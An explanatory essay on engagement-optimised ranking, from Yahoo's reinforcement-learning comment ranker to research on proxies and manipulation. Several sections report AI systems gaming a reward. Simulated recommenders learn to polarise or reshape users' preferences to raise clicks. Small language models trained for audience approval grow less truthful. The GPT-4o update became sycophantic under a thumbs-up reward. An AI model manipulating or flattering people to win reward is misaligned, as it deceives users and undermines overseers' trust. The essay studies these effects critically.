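To learn from a visit, Yahoo's system has to match the reading time with the comments the reader saw. It saves each comment's features when it displays the comment, because they soon go out of date. A comment that had three upvotes when the reader saw it may have 300 an hour later, and training on the later figure would lead the network to associate the reading time with the wrong number of upvotes.

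The live system collected these records into a new training set every hour, according to Vespa. The patent gives batches of one or two hours as examples. Ideally the network would learn after every visit, but the data takes time to process. Each round of training adjusts the current weights using the new batch.

The inventors also describe an optional safety check, which compares the updated network with the previous one on earlier records and restores the old weights if the new ones don't produce better-rewarded rankings. This guards against a bad batch of data, such as an hour in which one extraordinary news story distorted everyone's reading. But a network that increased reading time by promoting quarrels would still pass, because the check uses the same reward as the training.

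Yahoo stored the weights in a single document that the software read with each request, so new weights took effect as soon as the document changed, without a restart. The cycle then began again with the next reader.

The patent also claims that the operator can change the objective without retraining the scoring model. Presumably this means Yahoo could switch to a different reward and continue from the current weights. A network trained only on reading time has no information about what would serve another goal, so it would still have to learn from new visits.

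### Position bias

Readers look mostly at the top of a list, so comments there collect more reactions than equally good ones further down. This is called position bias. Suppose 5% of readers upvote a comment at the top, and 1% upvote the same comment in tenth place. After 10,000 readers, two equally good comments in those positions will have 500 and 100 votes. A ranking based on votes will then keep the first comment at the top, where it will collect still more.

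If the two comments swapped places for half the readers, each would get 300 votes. Yahoo's random orders have a similar effect, though they don't divide the places equally. In the three-comment example, C comes first for 9% of readers. If a million people visit the page, 90,000 will see C at the top, which is enough to measure whether they stay longer. This would be impossible if comments were always sorted by score, because C would never come first.

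Random orders remove only part of the bias. The system can compare reading times fairly because the probability of each order is known. But the network's inputs include upvote and reply counts, which still depend on where a comment appeared. A appears first 67% of the time and C only 9%, so A will collect more votes even if the two are equally good, and the network may score A higher as a result. Miller's suggestion of counting votes per view would help, particularly if it also accounted for the position of each view.

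Apart from the ethical questions about experimenting on readers, exploration has a practical drawback on a news site, because it mainly benefits later readers. There may be few of them, since articles lose their audience quickly. Yahoo's approach makes most sense because the network applies what it learns to other articles. If it had to learn about each comment separately, a story could be old before the system found its best comments.

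### A 20% rise in reading time

At the time of the engineering post, Yahoo's system held about a billion comments. It handled 12,000 queries a second and roughly twice as many writes, including new comments and updates such as votes. It ran on 128 machines in five regional data centres. The neural network raised the average response time from about 4 milliseconds to 7, too small a delay for a reader to notice.

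Vespa reports that average dwell time rose by 20% after the switch to the neural network with reinforcement learning. It does not describe the comparison, such as how long it ran or whether some readers kept the old ranking. A busy month for news could also have raised reading time. Still, such a large change on a site with so many readers is unlikely to be pure chance.

It is less clear how much of the rise came from reinforcement learning, because Yahoo replaced a handwritten formula with a neural network and changed the training target at the same time. A network trained by supervised learning to predict reading time might have achieved much of the gain, but neither the post nor the patent includes that comparison.

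An average can also rise in different ways. If 100 readers stay for 50 seconds each, the average rises to 60 seconds if everyone stays ten seconds longer, or if ten people stay 100 seconds longer and the other 90 don't change. The first would suggest that the comments had improved for most readers, while the second could mean that the ranker had found something that absorbs a small group, such as a running argument.

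The post includes no measure of comment quality, so the extra time may not reflect better comments. Long comments, for example, take longer to read whether or not they are good. To check, Yahoo could have asked a sample of readers whether the comments were worth reading, or had moderators rate the top ten before and after the switch.

The votes that go into the network are also an unreliable guide to quality. *The failure of online endorsement systems in investment communities* (2023) examines likes and dislikes on Yahoo Finance, one of the sites where the ranker operated. It concludes that psychological biases can prevent such votes from separating valuable information from noise. For example, an investor who owns a share may like any comment that predicts its price will rise.

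According to the patent, toxic comments can drive people away from a platform, and the top comments should ideally be relevant, non-toxic and engaging. The network's inputs include a toxicity score, but this doesn't make it avoid toxic comments, because it uses the score like any other feature, to predict what will keep readers on the page. If insults do that, training will lead the network to use the toxicity score to find insulting comments and rank them higher.

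To discourage toxicity, the designers have to put it in the reward. The patent mentions this only as an option, a reward that increases dwell time while minimising overall toxicity, and gives no formula. A simple version would subtract a penalty from the reading time:

reward = dwell time − λ × toxicity

Someone must then choose λ, which sets how many seconds of reading offset one unit of toxicity. If λ is too low, the penalty has little effect, but if it is too high, the system may promote bland comments that nobody reads. Nothing in the post indicates that Yahoo used such a penalty in the live system.

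### The suspension of Yahoo's comments

In July 2020, about a year after applying for the patent, Yahoo suspended comments on all its articles. Slashdot's *Yahoo Disables All Article Comments* reproduces the notice that replaced them, in which Yahoo described its goal as "a safe and engaging place for users to connect". Yahoo called the suspension temporary and asked readers to fill in a survey. It had closed the comments on Yahoo News once before, from late 2006 to early 2010, partly because of moderation problems.

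Yahoo decided that readers would be better off without comments for a while, even though its ranker had kept people reading them for longer. This illustrates that a 20% rise in dwell time is weak evidence of a healthy discussion. The suspension doesn't prove that the ranker had failed, because the notice did not mention ranking and a comment section can be hard to moderate however the software orders it.

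Comments have since returned to Yahoo News, but neither Yahoo nor Vespa appears to have said publicly whether the old ranker is in use again. In October 2022, OpenWeb, a company that supplies comment sections to publishers, listed Yahoo as a user of its technology but did not specify which parts of Yahoo used it. OpenWeb was in bankruptcy proceedings by October 2026, according to AdExchanger's *The Comment Section Dies A Second Death*. Yahoo received its patent in 2023, when the ranker may already have been out of service for nearly three years.

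### Planning ahead in larger recommenders

In Yahoo's patent, the ranker treats each page view as a separate, one-step contextual bandit problem. Each possible order of the comments is an arm, meaning an action the ranker can choose. The only reward for an order is the time that one reader spends on it.

Suppose the ranker puts a provocative comment at the top at nine o'clock, and by ten it has started a long argument. The ranker may well promote the argument at ten because it holds readers' attention, but training gives the nine o'clock ranking no credit for starting it. A one-step ranker can therefore learn to show existing arguments, while one that planned ahead could also learn to start them.

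*DRN* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applied planning to news recommendation, using a deep Q-learning system that ran in a commercial news app. In the paper's example, a reader is equally likely to click on a thunderstorm alert and on a story about the basketball player Kobe Bryant. The reader will need no more news about the storm after reading the alert, but will probably want more basketball news after reading the Bryant story. The system adds the discounted value of expected future clicks to the value of the immediate click, so it recommends the Bryant story.

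The example also shows a problem with the reward. The thunderstorm alert tells readers everything they need to know, so they read no further. The system scores the alert lower for this, even though most people would probably want to see it.

Zheng and colleagues based the reward on both clicks and a measure of how active each user was, which depended on how soon they returned to the app. This penalises recommendations that attract clicks but discourage people from returning. But a later visit is hard to attribute to any one article, since people also return out of habit or because something important has happened.

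The news system's timing was similar to Yahoo's. It made a major update about once an hour, because the average article received its last click 4.1 hours after publication. Its method of exploration was different from Yahoo's. Random choice can produce completely unrelated articles, so Zheng and colleagues recommended a mixture of articles from the current network and a slightly altered copy of it. They then moved the network towards the copy if the copy's choices did better.

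Other companies adopted planning around the same time. *Reinforcement Learning for Recommendations and Search* describes a deep Q-network at JD, a Chinese online retailer, that learned from the products people skipped as well as those they clicked. In 2018, Facebook released Horizon, a general reinforcement learning platform, and used it to decide which push notifications to send. Planning is useful there because a notification can get a click today and still lead the user to turn notifications off.

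In 2019, Google researchers described a YouTube recommender trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method. It chose among millions of videos and counted discounted future rewards. It had to learn largely from records of what other recommenders had shown. To correct for this, it gave more weight to choices it would make more often than they did. If the old system showed a video 1% of the time and the new one would show it 5% of the time, that record gets five times the weight. Yahoo had less need for this correction because its network learned each hour from comment orders sampled using its own recent scores.

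A later YouTube system combines reaction predictors with reinforcement learning. Like a weighted engagement score, *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) uses predictions of users' short-term behaviour, but it learns how to turn them into a list of recommendations. Its objective is long-term user satisfaction, and it includes a method to keep the balance between multiple objectives stable. Google tested the system in live experiments and then deployed it. Satisfaction, like interest, can't be observed directly, so this objective also depends on a proxy.

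OneRec, which the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou introduced in 2025, is closer to a language model. Most large recommenders narrow down millions of videos in several stages, with a separate model for each, but OneRec uses one model to generate its recommendations directly. For the reinforcement learning stage, another model predicts how a user will react to a video and combines the predicted reactions, such as watching and liking, into a preference score. Training then makes OneRec more likely to recommend videos with high scores. The score covers the user's reaction to that video and not what they will do on later visits, so in this respect OneRec acts one step at a time, like Yahoo's ranker.

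Kuaishou reported that OneRec increased the time people spent in its main app by 0.54%, and in its lighter version by 1.24%. These figures compare the whole new system with the old one, so they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Yahoo's 20% increase is much larger, but it covers only the time spent on comments, a small part of a visit, and Yahoo started from a formula that staff had written by hand. Kuaishou measured all the time people spent in the app, and its engineers had already been optimising the old system for years.

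## How an optimised score comes to reward something other than quality

Yahoo and Kuaishou both trained systems to increase the time people spend, and both succeeded. Whether people also saw better material depends on why the time increased. A ranker can select items that score well for reasons other than quality. Over many visits, it can also change readers in ways that raise their scores, and it can lead writers to produce whatever scores well. Each of these effects requires particular conditions, and without them a higher score may be harmless or even good.

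### Selecting on a proxy

Suppose the time a reader spends on a comment depends on its quality and its heat, meaning how strongly it provokes people. Both run from 0 to 1:

dwell time in seconds = 10 × quality + 20 × heat

Comment A is a careful answer, with quality 0.9 and heat 0.1, so readers spend 11 seconds on it. Comment B is angry, with quality 0.3 and heat 0.8, and readers spend 19 seconds on it. If a system picks between them at random, the average quality shown is 0.6. If it instead picks the comment with the higher dwell time, it always shows B, and average quality falls to 0.3.

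Partial optimisation gives a result in between. If a Plackett–Luce ranker like Yahoo's scored A at 1.1 and B at 1.9, it would put B first 69% of the time, and the top comment's average quality would be 0.49. As training pushes the scores further apart, dwell time rises and quality falls.

Dwell time has some use as a measure of quality here, because people would spend longer on A if its author improved the answer. But heat increases dwell time more than quality does, and the worse comment has far more heat.

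This is an example of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is too strong as a universal rule. For example, if A had a heat of 0.8 and B a heat of 0.1, their dwell times would be 25 and 5 seconds. Optimisation would then pick A every time, and average quality would rise from 0.6 to 0.9.

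In this example, optimisation does harm only if B's heat exceeds A's by more than 0.3, because A's advantage in quality is worth 6 seconds and 0.3 of heat is worth the same. With thousands of comments, what matters is the correlation between quality and heat, ρ. If the two vary equally, the correlation between dwell time and quality is

(10 + 20ρ) / √(500 + 400ρ)

The table shows what happens to quality when a ranker keeps only the comments with the longest dwell times, assuming quality and dwell time both follow a bell curve. The last two columns give the average quality of the comments it keeps, in standard deviations above or below the average for all comments.

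| Correlation of quality and heat | Correlation of dwell time and quality | Quality of top 10% | Quality of top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.76 | +1.3 | +2.0 |
| 0 | 0.45 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −0.45 | −0.8 | −1.2 |

Selecting on dwell time lowers quality only if the correlation between heat and quality is below −0.5, even though heat counts for twice as much as quality. When heat and quality are unrelated, the top 1% by dwell time are still much better than average, but the gain in quality is less than half the +2.7 that selecting directly on quality would give.

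Stricter selection makes a good proxy more helpful and a bad one more harmful. Better prediction has the same effect, so these changes don't require reinforcement learning. A reaction predictor that forecast dwell time perfectly and ranked by it would show B as reliably as a learning policy.

The correlation between engagement and quality probably differs between topics. The comment that keeps people on the page longest may well be the most useful one under a recipe, but this is less likely under an article about immigration.

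### Changing the reader

A ranker that serves the same people repeatedly can also affect what they respond to. Suppose a calm reader yields a reward of 1 per visit. A provoking post puts that reader off a little today, yielding only 0.8, but the reader comes back angrier and yields 1.5 on every later visit. With a discount factor of γ, the totals are:

- leave the reader calm: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)
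- provoke the reader: 0.8 + 1.5γ + 1.5γ² + … = 0.8 + 1.5γ / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, provoking readers is worth 14.3 to the agent and not provoking them is worth 10, so a far-sighted agent provokes. An agent that ignores future visits (γ = 0) doesn't, because provoking is then worth 0.8 and not provoking is worth 1. Provoking becomes the better choice once γ passes about 0.29, when the agent still gives the next visit less than a third of the weight of this one. With these numbers, almost any agent that gives serious weight to future visits would provoke its readers.

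The result depends on how provoked readers behave. If they drift away and yield only 0.5 per visit, provoking them is worth 5.3 at γ = 0.9, so a far-sighted agent would choose the alternative, which is worth 10. If the provoking post yielded 1.2 today instead of 0.8, its long-run value would rise only to 5.7 and a far-sighted agent would still avoid it, but a short-sighted agent would show it no matter how many readers it drove away.

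Some real readers would presumably leave when provoked, and others would become angrier regulars. With the original 0.8, a far-sighted agent that cannot tell the two groups apart gains from provoking readers if more than about 52% of them become angrier regulars. An agent that can tell them apart does better by provoking only those who will stay.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies whether making a system short-sighted reliably removes this incentive. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. A recommender can cause one by driving some users away or by changing what the others like. Such a shift isn't always bad, since a collision alarm that prevents crashes also changes the data it will receive.

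In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns half a point more now but reduces the next reward by a full point. An agent with a discount factor of 0 ignores future rewards, so it should defect, and under ordinary policy gradient training it did.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, giving up immediate reward for later reward, although each one's discount factor was still 0. Selection favoured learners that benefited from their own earlier choices. A short-sighted Q-learning agent also failed by learning to cooperate in three runs out of five, without any such selection. It usually repeated its previous choice, so its cooperation tended to coincide with high rewards.

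Another experiment used a toy news recommender that predicted which type of article a user would click. In the simulation, seeing a topic always increased a user's interest in it, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left.

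The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that less accurate learners cannot exploit the incentive. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner between copies of the environment so that it could not benefit from its own influence. This largely worked in the cooperation game, but not in the news recommender.

Companies may do something similar to population-based training by hand. If staff run several versions of a ranker for months and keep the one with the most active users, they are selecting for long-term effects, even if each version optimises only one step ahead. Yahoo's ranker had no incentive to start arguments, but choosing between versions in this way could have favoured one that happened to start them.

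In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define *user tampering* as a recommender's manipulation of users' opinions to increase later engagement. They call tampering learnable if changing a user's opinions would increase the reward. A system exploits this opportunity only if its policy differs from the one it would have learned had recommendations not affected opinions.

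Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate an agent that makes 30 recommendations to a user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The agent earns reward from clicks and cannot see the user's opinions. In the simulation, showing users articles from the opposing side raises their chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

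They trained the agent by Q-learning on five kinds of user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. During the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and for the rest of the session it showed them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users.

A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one, so the agent loses about two clicks by showing seven right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones. If those articles raise the user's interest in left-wing articles to the maximum, the agent gains about five clicks over the last 15 recommendations.

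The agent left the centrist alone because it had no way to increase its reward from that user. It used the same strategy on types of user that were not in its training, so it had learned more than how to treat the five users it trained on.

But the strategy earned little more reward than a simple rule that recommended the first ten articles at random and then stuck to the source with the best record. Some of the rule's random choices would also have polarised users by accident. The result is still concerning because Q-learning learned to tamper each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the agent, even though a much less manipulative policy earned nearly as much reward.

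This result depends on the assumption that opposing articles polarise people. If those articles made users more moderate, the same strategy would lose clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation shows what a recommender can learn, but gives less evidence of how tampering would appear on a real platform.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a more detailed simulation, in which users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain preferences also choose more predictably, so a recommender can score higher by moving people towards those preferences.

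Carroll and colleagues compared a policy trained to maximise long-term engagement with a short-sighted one. They measured engagement and how well the chosen items would have suited both users' initial preferences and the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations.

| Measure | Short-sighted | Far-sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, given users' current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 |
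| Fit with their original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Fit with preferences formed under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The far-sighted policy produced about 31% more engagement, but its users ended up choosing things that, on average, they would not have valued at all under their original preferences. Those preferences are a debatable standard because people's tastes can change for good reasons, such as learning more about a subject. The comparison with random recommendations is therefore useful, though an entirely random feed is hardly natural either.

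The short-sighted policy also moved users towards the more profitable preferences, though less strongly, so removing the incentive to change people does not remove the effect. A ranker that shows people more of what they clicked yesterday can narrow their interests even if it is not optimised to change them.

No published study appears to have shown a deployed recommender learning to change its users to increase its reward. All three studies simulated people and made it possible to increase the reward by influencing them. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on this incentive, and that the extent of manipulation in practice had yet to be measured.

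The effect would be hard to detect, so the lack of evidence for it is not strong evidence of safety. Outside researchers would need to know what a system showed each person over a long period and what that person would have come to like otherwise. To prove tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense, they would have to show both that users' opinions changed and that the policy made different choices because of the change.

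The news recommender that Zheng and colleagues tested and the 2019 YouTube recommender could in principle do this, because both counted later rewards. But opinions change slowly, and a much later reward is hard to trace to one recommendation. That difficulty may protect users more than any deliberate safeguard does.

### Changing the writers

A ranker can influence what people write even if it is optimised only for the next click. It determines how many people see each comment, and therefore how many likes and replies the writer gets. Writers can see this feedback and use it to decide what to write next.

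In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) tested whether people learn to express outrage in this way. They collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users and trained software to recognise moral outrage, defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They then compared the likes and shares each user received for outrage on one day with how much outrage that user expressed the next day.

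When the feedback doubled, people posted 2–3% more outraged tweets the next day. This effect is small, but it could add up over time and across many users. The analysis adjusted for how often people tweeted, their number of followers and the feedback on their other tweets, but a correlation cannot establish that likes caused the outrage. A growing scandal, for example, might increase both.

Two experiments, each with 120 participants, provide better evidence of causation. Participants repeatedly chose between an outraged and a neutral political tweet to post in a simulated network, and tried to earn as many likes as possible. When outrage earned more likes, they chose it more often as the 30 rounds went on. In one version of the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes, and participants learned to post those instead.

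On real platforms, outrage often gets more engagement. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites an earlier finding that each word with both moral and emotional content raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20%. If the increases multiply, a tweet with three such words would be expected to get about 73% more retweets than one with none.

Writers also copy the people around them. Brady and colleagues found more outrage among users whose networks were politically extreme, even after adjusting for the users' own politics. Feedback had a weaker effect on these users, perhaps because they could already see what was normal in their network. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports that people perceive more outrage in individual posts than the writers feel, which leads them to believe hostility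 is more normal than it is. A ranker that moves a few furious comments to the top could therefore influence people who have never received a like for an angry comment.

Writers can also turn a harmless proxy into a harmful one by adapting to it. Suppose exciting headlines are no more or less likely to be true than dull ones. Every writer drafts ten headlines, five true and five false, with excitement scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Honest writers publish their most exciting true headline, which scores 0.83 on average. Dishonest writers publish the most exciting of all ten, which scores 0.91 on average and is false half the time. If the two groups are equally large, the published false headlines average 0.91 and the true ones only 0.86. Excitement and truth were unrelated in the drafts but are negatively related in the published headlines, so ranking by excitement now favours false ones.

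This happens only when writers want an audience and are willing to give something up for it. If everyone in the example had refused to publish false headlines, ranking by excitement would not have reduced accuracy. A small forum where people write mainly to help one another and rarely check their scores may also be fairly safe.

A language model can go through the same process much faster, since training can optimise it solely for success with an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write social media posts about news articles. For each article, a model wrote two posts, and 20 simulated readers, played by another language model, chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model to imitate its winning posts, a simple relative of reinforcement learning. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also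 learned to predict the readers' reasons for their choices.

After training with text feedback, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time. The share that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 in a test on 1,024 articles. This happened even though El and Zou had instructed the models to remain truthful. In one case, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that there had been 80.

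The 188.6% figure appears in the paper's abstract, but it is the largest of eight results for disinformation on social media. El and Zou used two training methods on two models, and repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies. Disinformation changed as follows:

| Model and training method | Audience with biographies | Audience with demographic profiles |
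|---|---|---|
| Qwen, imitating winners | +139% | −12% |
| Qwen, with text feedback | +189% | +77% |
| Llama, imitating winners | −15% | −25% |
| Llama, with text feedback | −29% | −3% |

Truthfulness fell in five of the eight cases, although the trained models won more often than the untrained ones in all eight. The experiment therefore shows that training for an audience can make a model less truthful, but not that it generally does. Some other effects were more consistent. Models that wrote election messages used more populist language after training with either audience, and product descriptions became more misleading on average.

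The simulated readers compared posts without seeing the original article, so they could penalise an invented detail only if it sounded wrong. El and Zou point out that real users might know more and penalise such details. They tested human preferences only for product descriptions, where people chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the rate in simulation. Whether the social media results would hold for human readers is unknown.

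OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related problem in a system already in public use. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning with several rewards, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that adding this reward, along with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

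Some expert testers thought the update's behaviour felt slightly off, but most automatic evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update. The company began withdrawing it within days, and explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This is a real case of a reward for approval changing what a machine writes. It doesn't show that the model had learned to change its users so that they would approve more often. Besides the ratings, other parts of the update, such as changes to the model's memory of users, may have contributed. The case also shows a weakness in testing, because a test that measures whether people are pleased will tend to pass a system that has learned to please them.

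### Retention and the platforms' case for engagement

Platforms have a serious reply to much of this, which is that engagement is only a means to an end. Their leaders mainly want retention, meaning that people still use the product months or years later. Teams often have targets for short-term engagement because it is easier to measure, but given a clear choice, companies would generally give up some engagement to keep more users.

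Engagement ranking does seem to help. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that it retains users, typically raising the number of daily active users by 1% to 9% in the long run compared with chronological feeds. In a 2020 experiment, giving some users chronological feeds for three months reduced the time they spent on Facebook by about 20% and on Instagram by about 10%. People presumably keep returning because they get something from it, and a random selection of all available posts would waste most of their time.

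The need to retain users should lead a platform to correct the worst errors of a proxy such as clicks. Clickbait gets clicks but disappoints readers, so a platform that wants them to return has a reason to demote it. Platforms have often found that retention rises when they do. YouTube followed the same logic when it switched from optimising clicks to optimising watch time.

It may seem odd that engagement and quality can both improve retention while being negatively related to each other, but there is no contradiction. Suppose that an item's effect on retention has a correlation of 0.4 with engagement and 0.3 with quality, and that engagement and quality have a correlation of −0.2. With all three on the same scale, the best linear forecast is

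retention = 0.48 × engagement + 0.40 × quality

Even a company that doesn't value quality for its own sake should then weight it nearly as heavily as engagement. If the company ranks by engagement alone, quality falls and users leave.

The argument is weaker for material that is hostile or offensive but not disappointing. Content such as abuse and extreme partisanship often attracts engagement, and platforms that demote it often lose some retention. Many demote it anyway, partly on principle and partly because advertisers and regulators object. A company that aimed only at retention would have less reason to demote it.

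Rewarding retention also extends the time horizon, which can help or hurt. In the earlier example, it protects readers if provocation drives them away, but if provocation turns them into angrier regulars, the score rises. Lambert and colleagues warn that the choice of horizon can allow a system to shift harm onto others. A site's retention figures will reflect the loss of a user who leaves because of abuse, but not the harm to the target of a campaign organised there if that person never had an account.

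The experiments that support the retention argument can also miss the effect on writers. A platform usually tests a new ranking by showing it to some readers and comparing them with everyone else. But the same people write for both groups. If the new ranking leads them to write angrier comments, both groups will see those comments, and the comparison will show little or no difference.

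## What popularity ranking favours in comment sections

Ranking by votes improves a discussion only if votes go mainly to good comments. Researchers can check this at newspapers where readers vote on comments and staff separately mark the ones they think best. Staff picks are only a proxy for quality, since editors have their own tastes and can't check every claim, but editors at least try to choose comments worth reading, while readers vote for many reasons.

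### Editors and voters at Der Standard

The Austrian newspaper Der Standard hosts one of the largest German-language forums. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (Böwing and Gildersleve, 2024) analyses 1.2 million comments on 5,874 of the newspaper's articles from September and October 2022. Readers can vote comments up or down. Journalists, community staff and a few volunteers can also pin comments to the top of the page, and they pin about one in 200.

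For each of the 1,511 discussions with pinned comments, Böwing and Gildersleve compared those comments with an equal number of the most upvoted ones. The average overlap, which is the number of comments on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 59.5%. For example, two lists of four comments that share three have an overlap of 60%. An earlier study of The New York Times found an overlap of only 17.2%.

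Chance would produce almost no overlap, because these discussions average 537 comments. But some of the agreement is circular, since pinned comments get votes because readers see them first, and editors may notice comments that already have many votes. The New York Times did not put its picks at the top by default, which may partly explain its lower figure.

Böwing and Gildersleve also estimated how features of a comment relate to pins and votes when the other features stay the same. Converted to percentages, some of their estimates are:

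| Feature | Odds of a pin | Upvotes | Downvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | +73% | +17% | +21% |
| Harder to read | +14% | +5% | +8% |
| More positive tone | +15% | −2% | −6% |
| Addresses someone as "you" | +24% | +7% | +33% |
| Author has more followers | +11% | +9% | −8% |
| Posted later | −70% | −22% | −24% |

Each figure is for an increase of one standard deviation, except for "you", which a comment either contains or doesn't. The "you" measure is rough because the German *Sie* can also mean "she" or "they" at the start of a sentence. The vocabulary measure partly reflects length, since comments of a few words could count as having no variety.

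Which comments a popularity ranking favours depends on how it counts votes. Böwing and Gildersleve conclude that readers prefer simpler comments than editors do, because complexity increases downvotes more than upvotes. Since complexity still increases upvotes, a ranking by upvotes alone would favour complex comments, while a ranking by the share of votes that are positive would slightly favour simpler ones. Comments with a positive tone get slightly fewer upvotes, but their downvotes fall by more, so counting only upvotes favours negative comments.

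### Measuring what a ranking rule favours

To compare ranking rules, Böwing and Gildersleve devised the Feature-Oriented Ranking Utility Metric (FORUM). It measures how strongly a rule moves comments with a given feature, such as relevance to the article, towards the top. For the first i comments, it calculates

Γᵢ = (T − R) / (B − R)

Here T is the total relevance of those comments, R is the total expected from a random order, and B is the highest total possible. If the rule does worse than random, the denominator is R − W instead, where W is the lowest total possible. FORUM is the average of Γ₁, Γ₂ and so on, up to the number of comments of interest. A score of 1 means the best possible order, 0 means no better than random, and −1 means the worst possible.

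Suppose four comments have relevance scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a rule puts the 3 first and the 4 second. After one comment, Γ is (3 − 2.5) / (4 − 2.5) = 0.33. After two, it is (7 − 5) / (7 − 5) = 1. FORUM for the first two comments is therefore 0.67. It would have been 1 if the rule had put the 4 first, so the metric also rewards putting the best comments first.

Böwing and Gildersleve applied FORUM to 66 rules, which combined 11 orderings with different ways of treating pins and replies. For the first ten comments, the strongest effects came from ranking comments by the upvotes a statistical model predicted. Compared with a random order, this raised FORUM by 0.42 for varied vocabulary, 0.30 for relevance and 0.27 for reading difficulty, and lowered it by 0.12 for positive tone. Pinning the editors' choices had much smaller effects, of 0.10 for vocabulary and 0.05 for relevance. The newspaper's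 default order, with the newest comments below the pins, was close to random on every feature.

This model predicts reactions and doesn't use reinforcement learning. Its effects were so strong partly because it based its predictions on these features, which turns a loose tendency among voters into a consistent rule. A learning policy that scores comments by their features, as Yahoo's did, could do the same. However, Böwing and Gildersleve only reordered old comments, so they couldn't observe how readers would have responded to the new orders.

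### What earns upvotes and replies

The Guardian showed comments in chronological order, so votes did not affect their position. Early comments still received more votes and replies, presumably because more people saw them. In *Top Comment or Flop Comment?*, Risch and Krestel (2020) corrected for this in a collection of 61 million comments by comparing each comment only with those in the same position in other discussions, such as the third comment under one article with the third comments under others.

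Jokes often got upvotes but rarely replies, while requests for other people's opinions got replies but few upvotes. One jibe at Brexit supporters received 2,615 upvotes and 3 replies, while a question about why some people so strongly opposed gay marriage received 82 upvotes and 20 replies. Sweeping claims about groups of people also tended to get few upvotes and many replies, often disapproving ones. A system rewarded for replies could therefore learn to promote comments that draw replies because readers think they are wrong.

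Upvotes may also reflect readers' politics. Of the Guardian readers surveyed after the 2017 British election, 73% had voted Labour and 8% Conservative. The most upvoted comments in the politics section mentioned Labour more often than the least upvoted ones, and the Conservatives less often. Risch and Krestel see this as evidence of political bias in voting. The pattern is suggestive, but counting words can't show whether a comment praised Labour or attacked it.

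Goyal and colleagues found that clearly written Reddit posts were more likely to score highly. Posts inviting broad discussion had about 43% higher odds of a high score than narrow requests for help, while posts with many questions had about 30% lower odds. Newcomers had about 6% lower odds than established members, though clear writing helped them more.

Tentative language also lowered a post's chances. This is a problem if votes serve as a measure of accuracy, because someone who is unsure should say so. Training a language model on such votes rewards it for sounding more certain than the evidence allows.

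### The effect of one early vote

Votes also influence later votes. A high score may mean that a comment is good or that it happened to get early upvotes, and ordinary voting records don't show which. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) therefore ran a five-month experiment on a news-sharing site similar to Reddit. They randomly gave 101,281 comments an upvote, a downvote or no extra vote.

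The next person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and the comment's final score was 25% higher on average. A fake downvote attracted more downvotes, but also more upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting it, and the two effects cancelled out. According to MIT News, upvotes attracted more upvotes in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, IT, entertainment or general news.

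*Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, *Science*, 2013) reports that the extra votes led more people to vote and changed how people voted. The effect did not depend on moving a comment up the page, because the site ordered comments by age.

Reddit's ranking does use votes, and a later experiment there gave almost the opposite result. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) added random votes to posts and comments in late 2013 and early 2014. One added upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average but had no significant effect on the average score of comments. One added downvote lowered a comment's final score by 37%.

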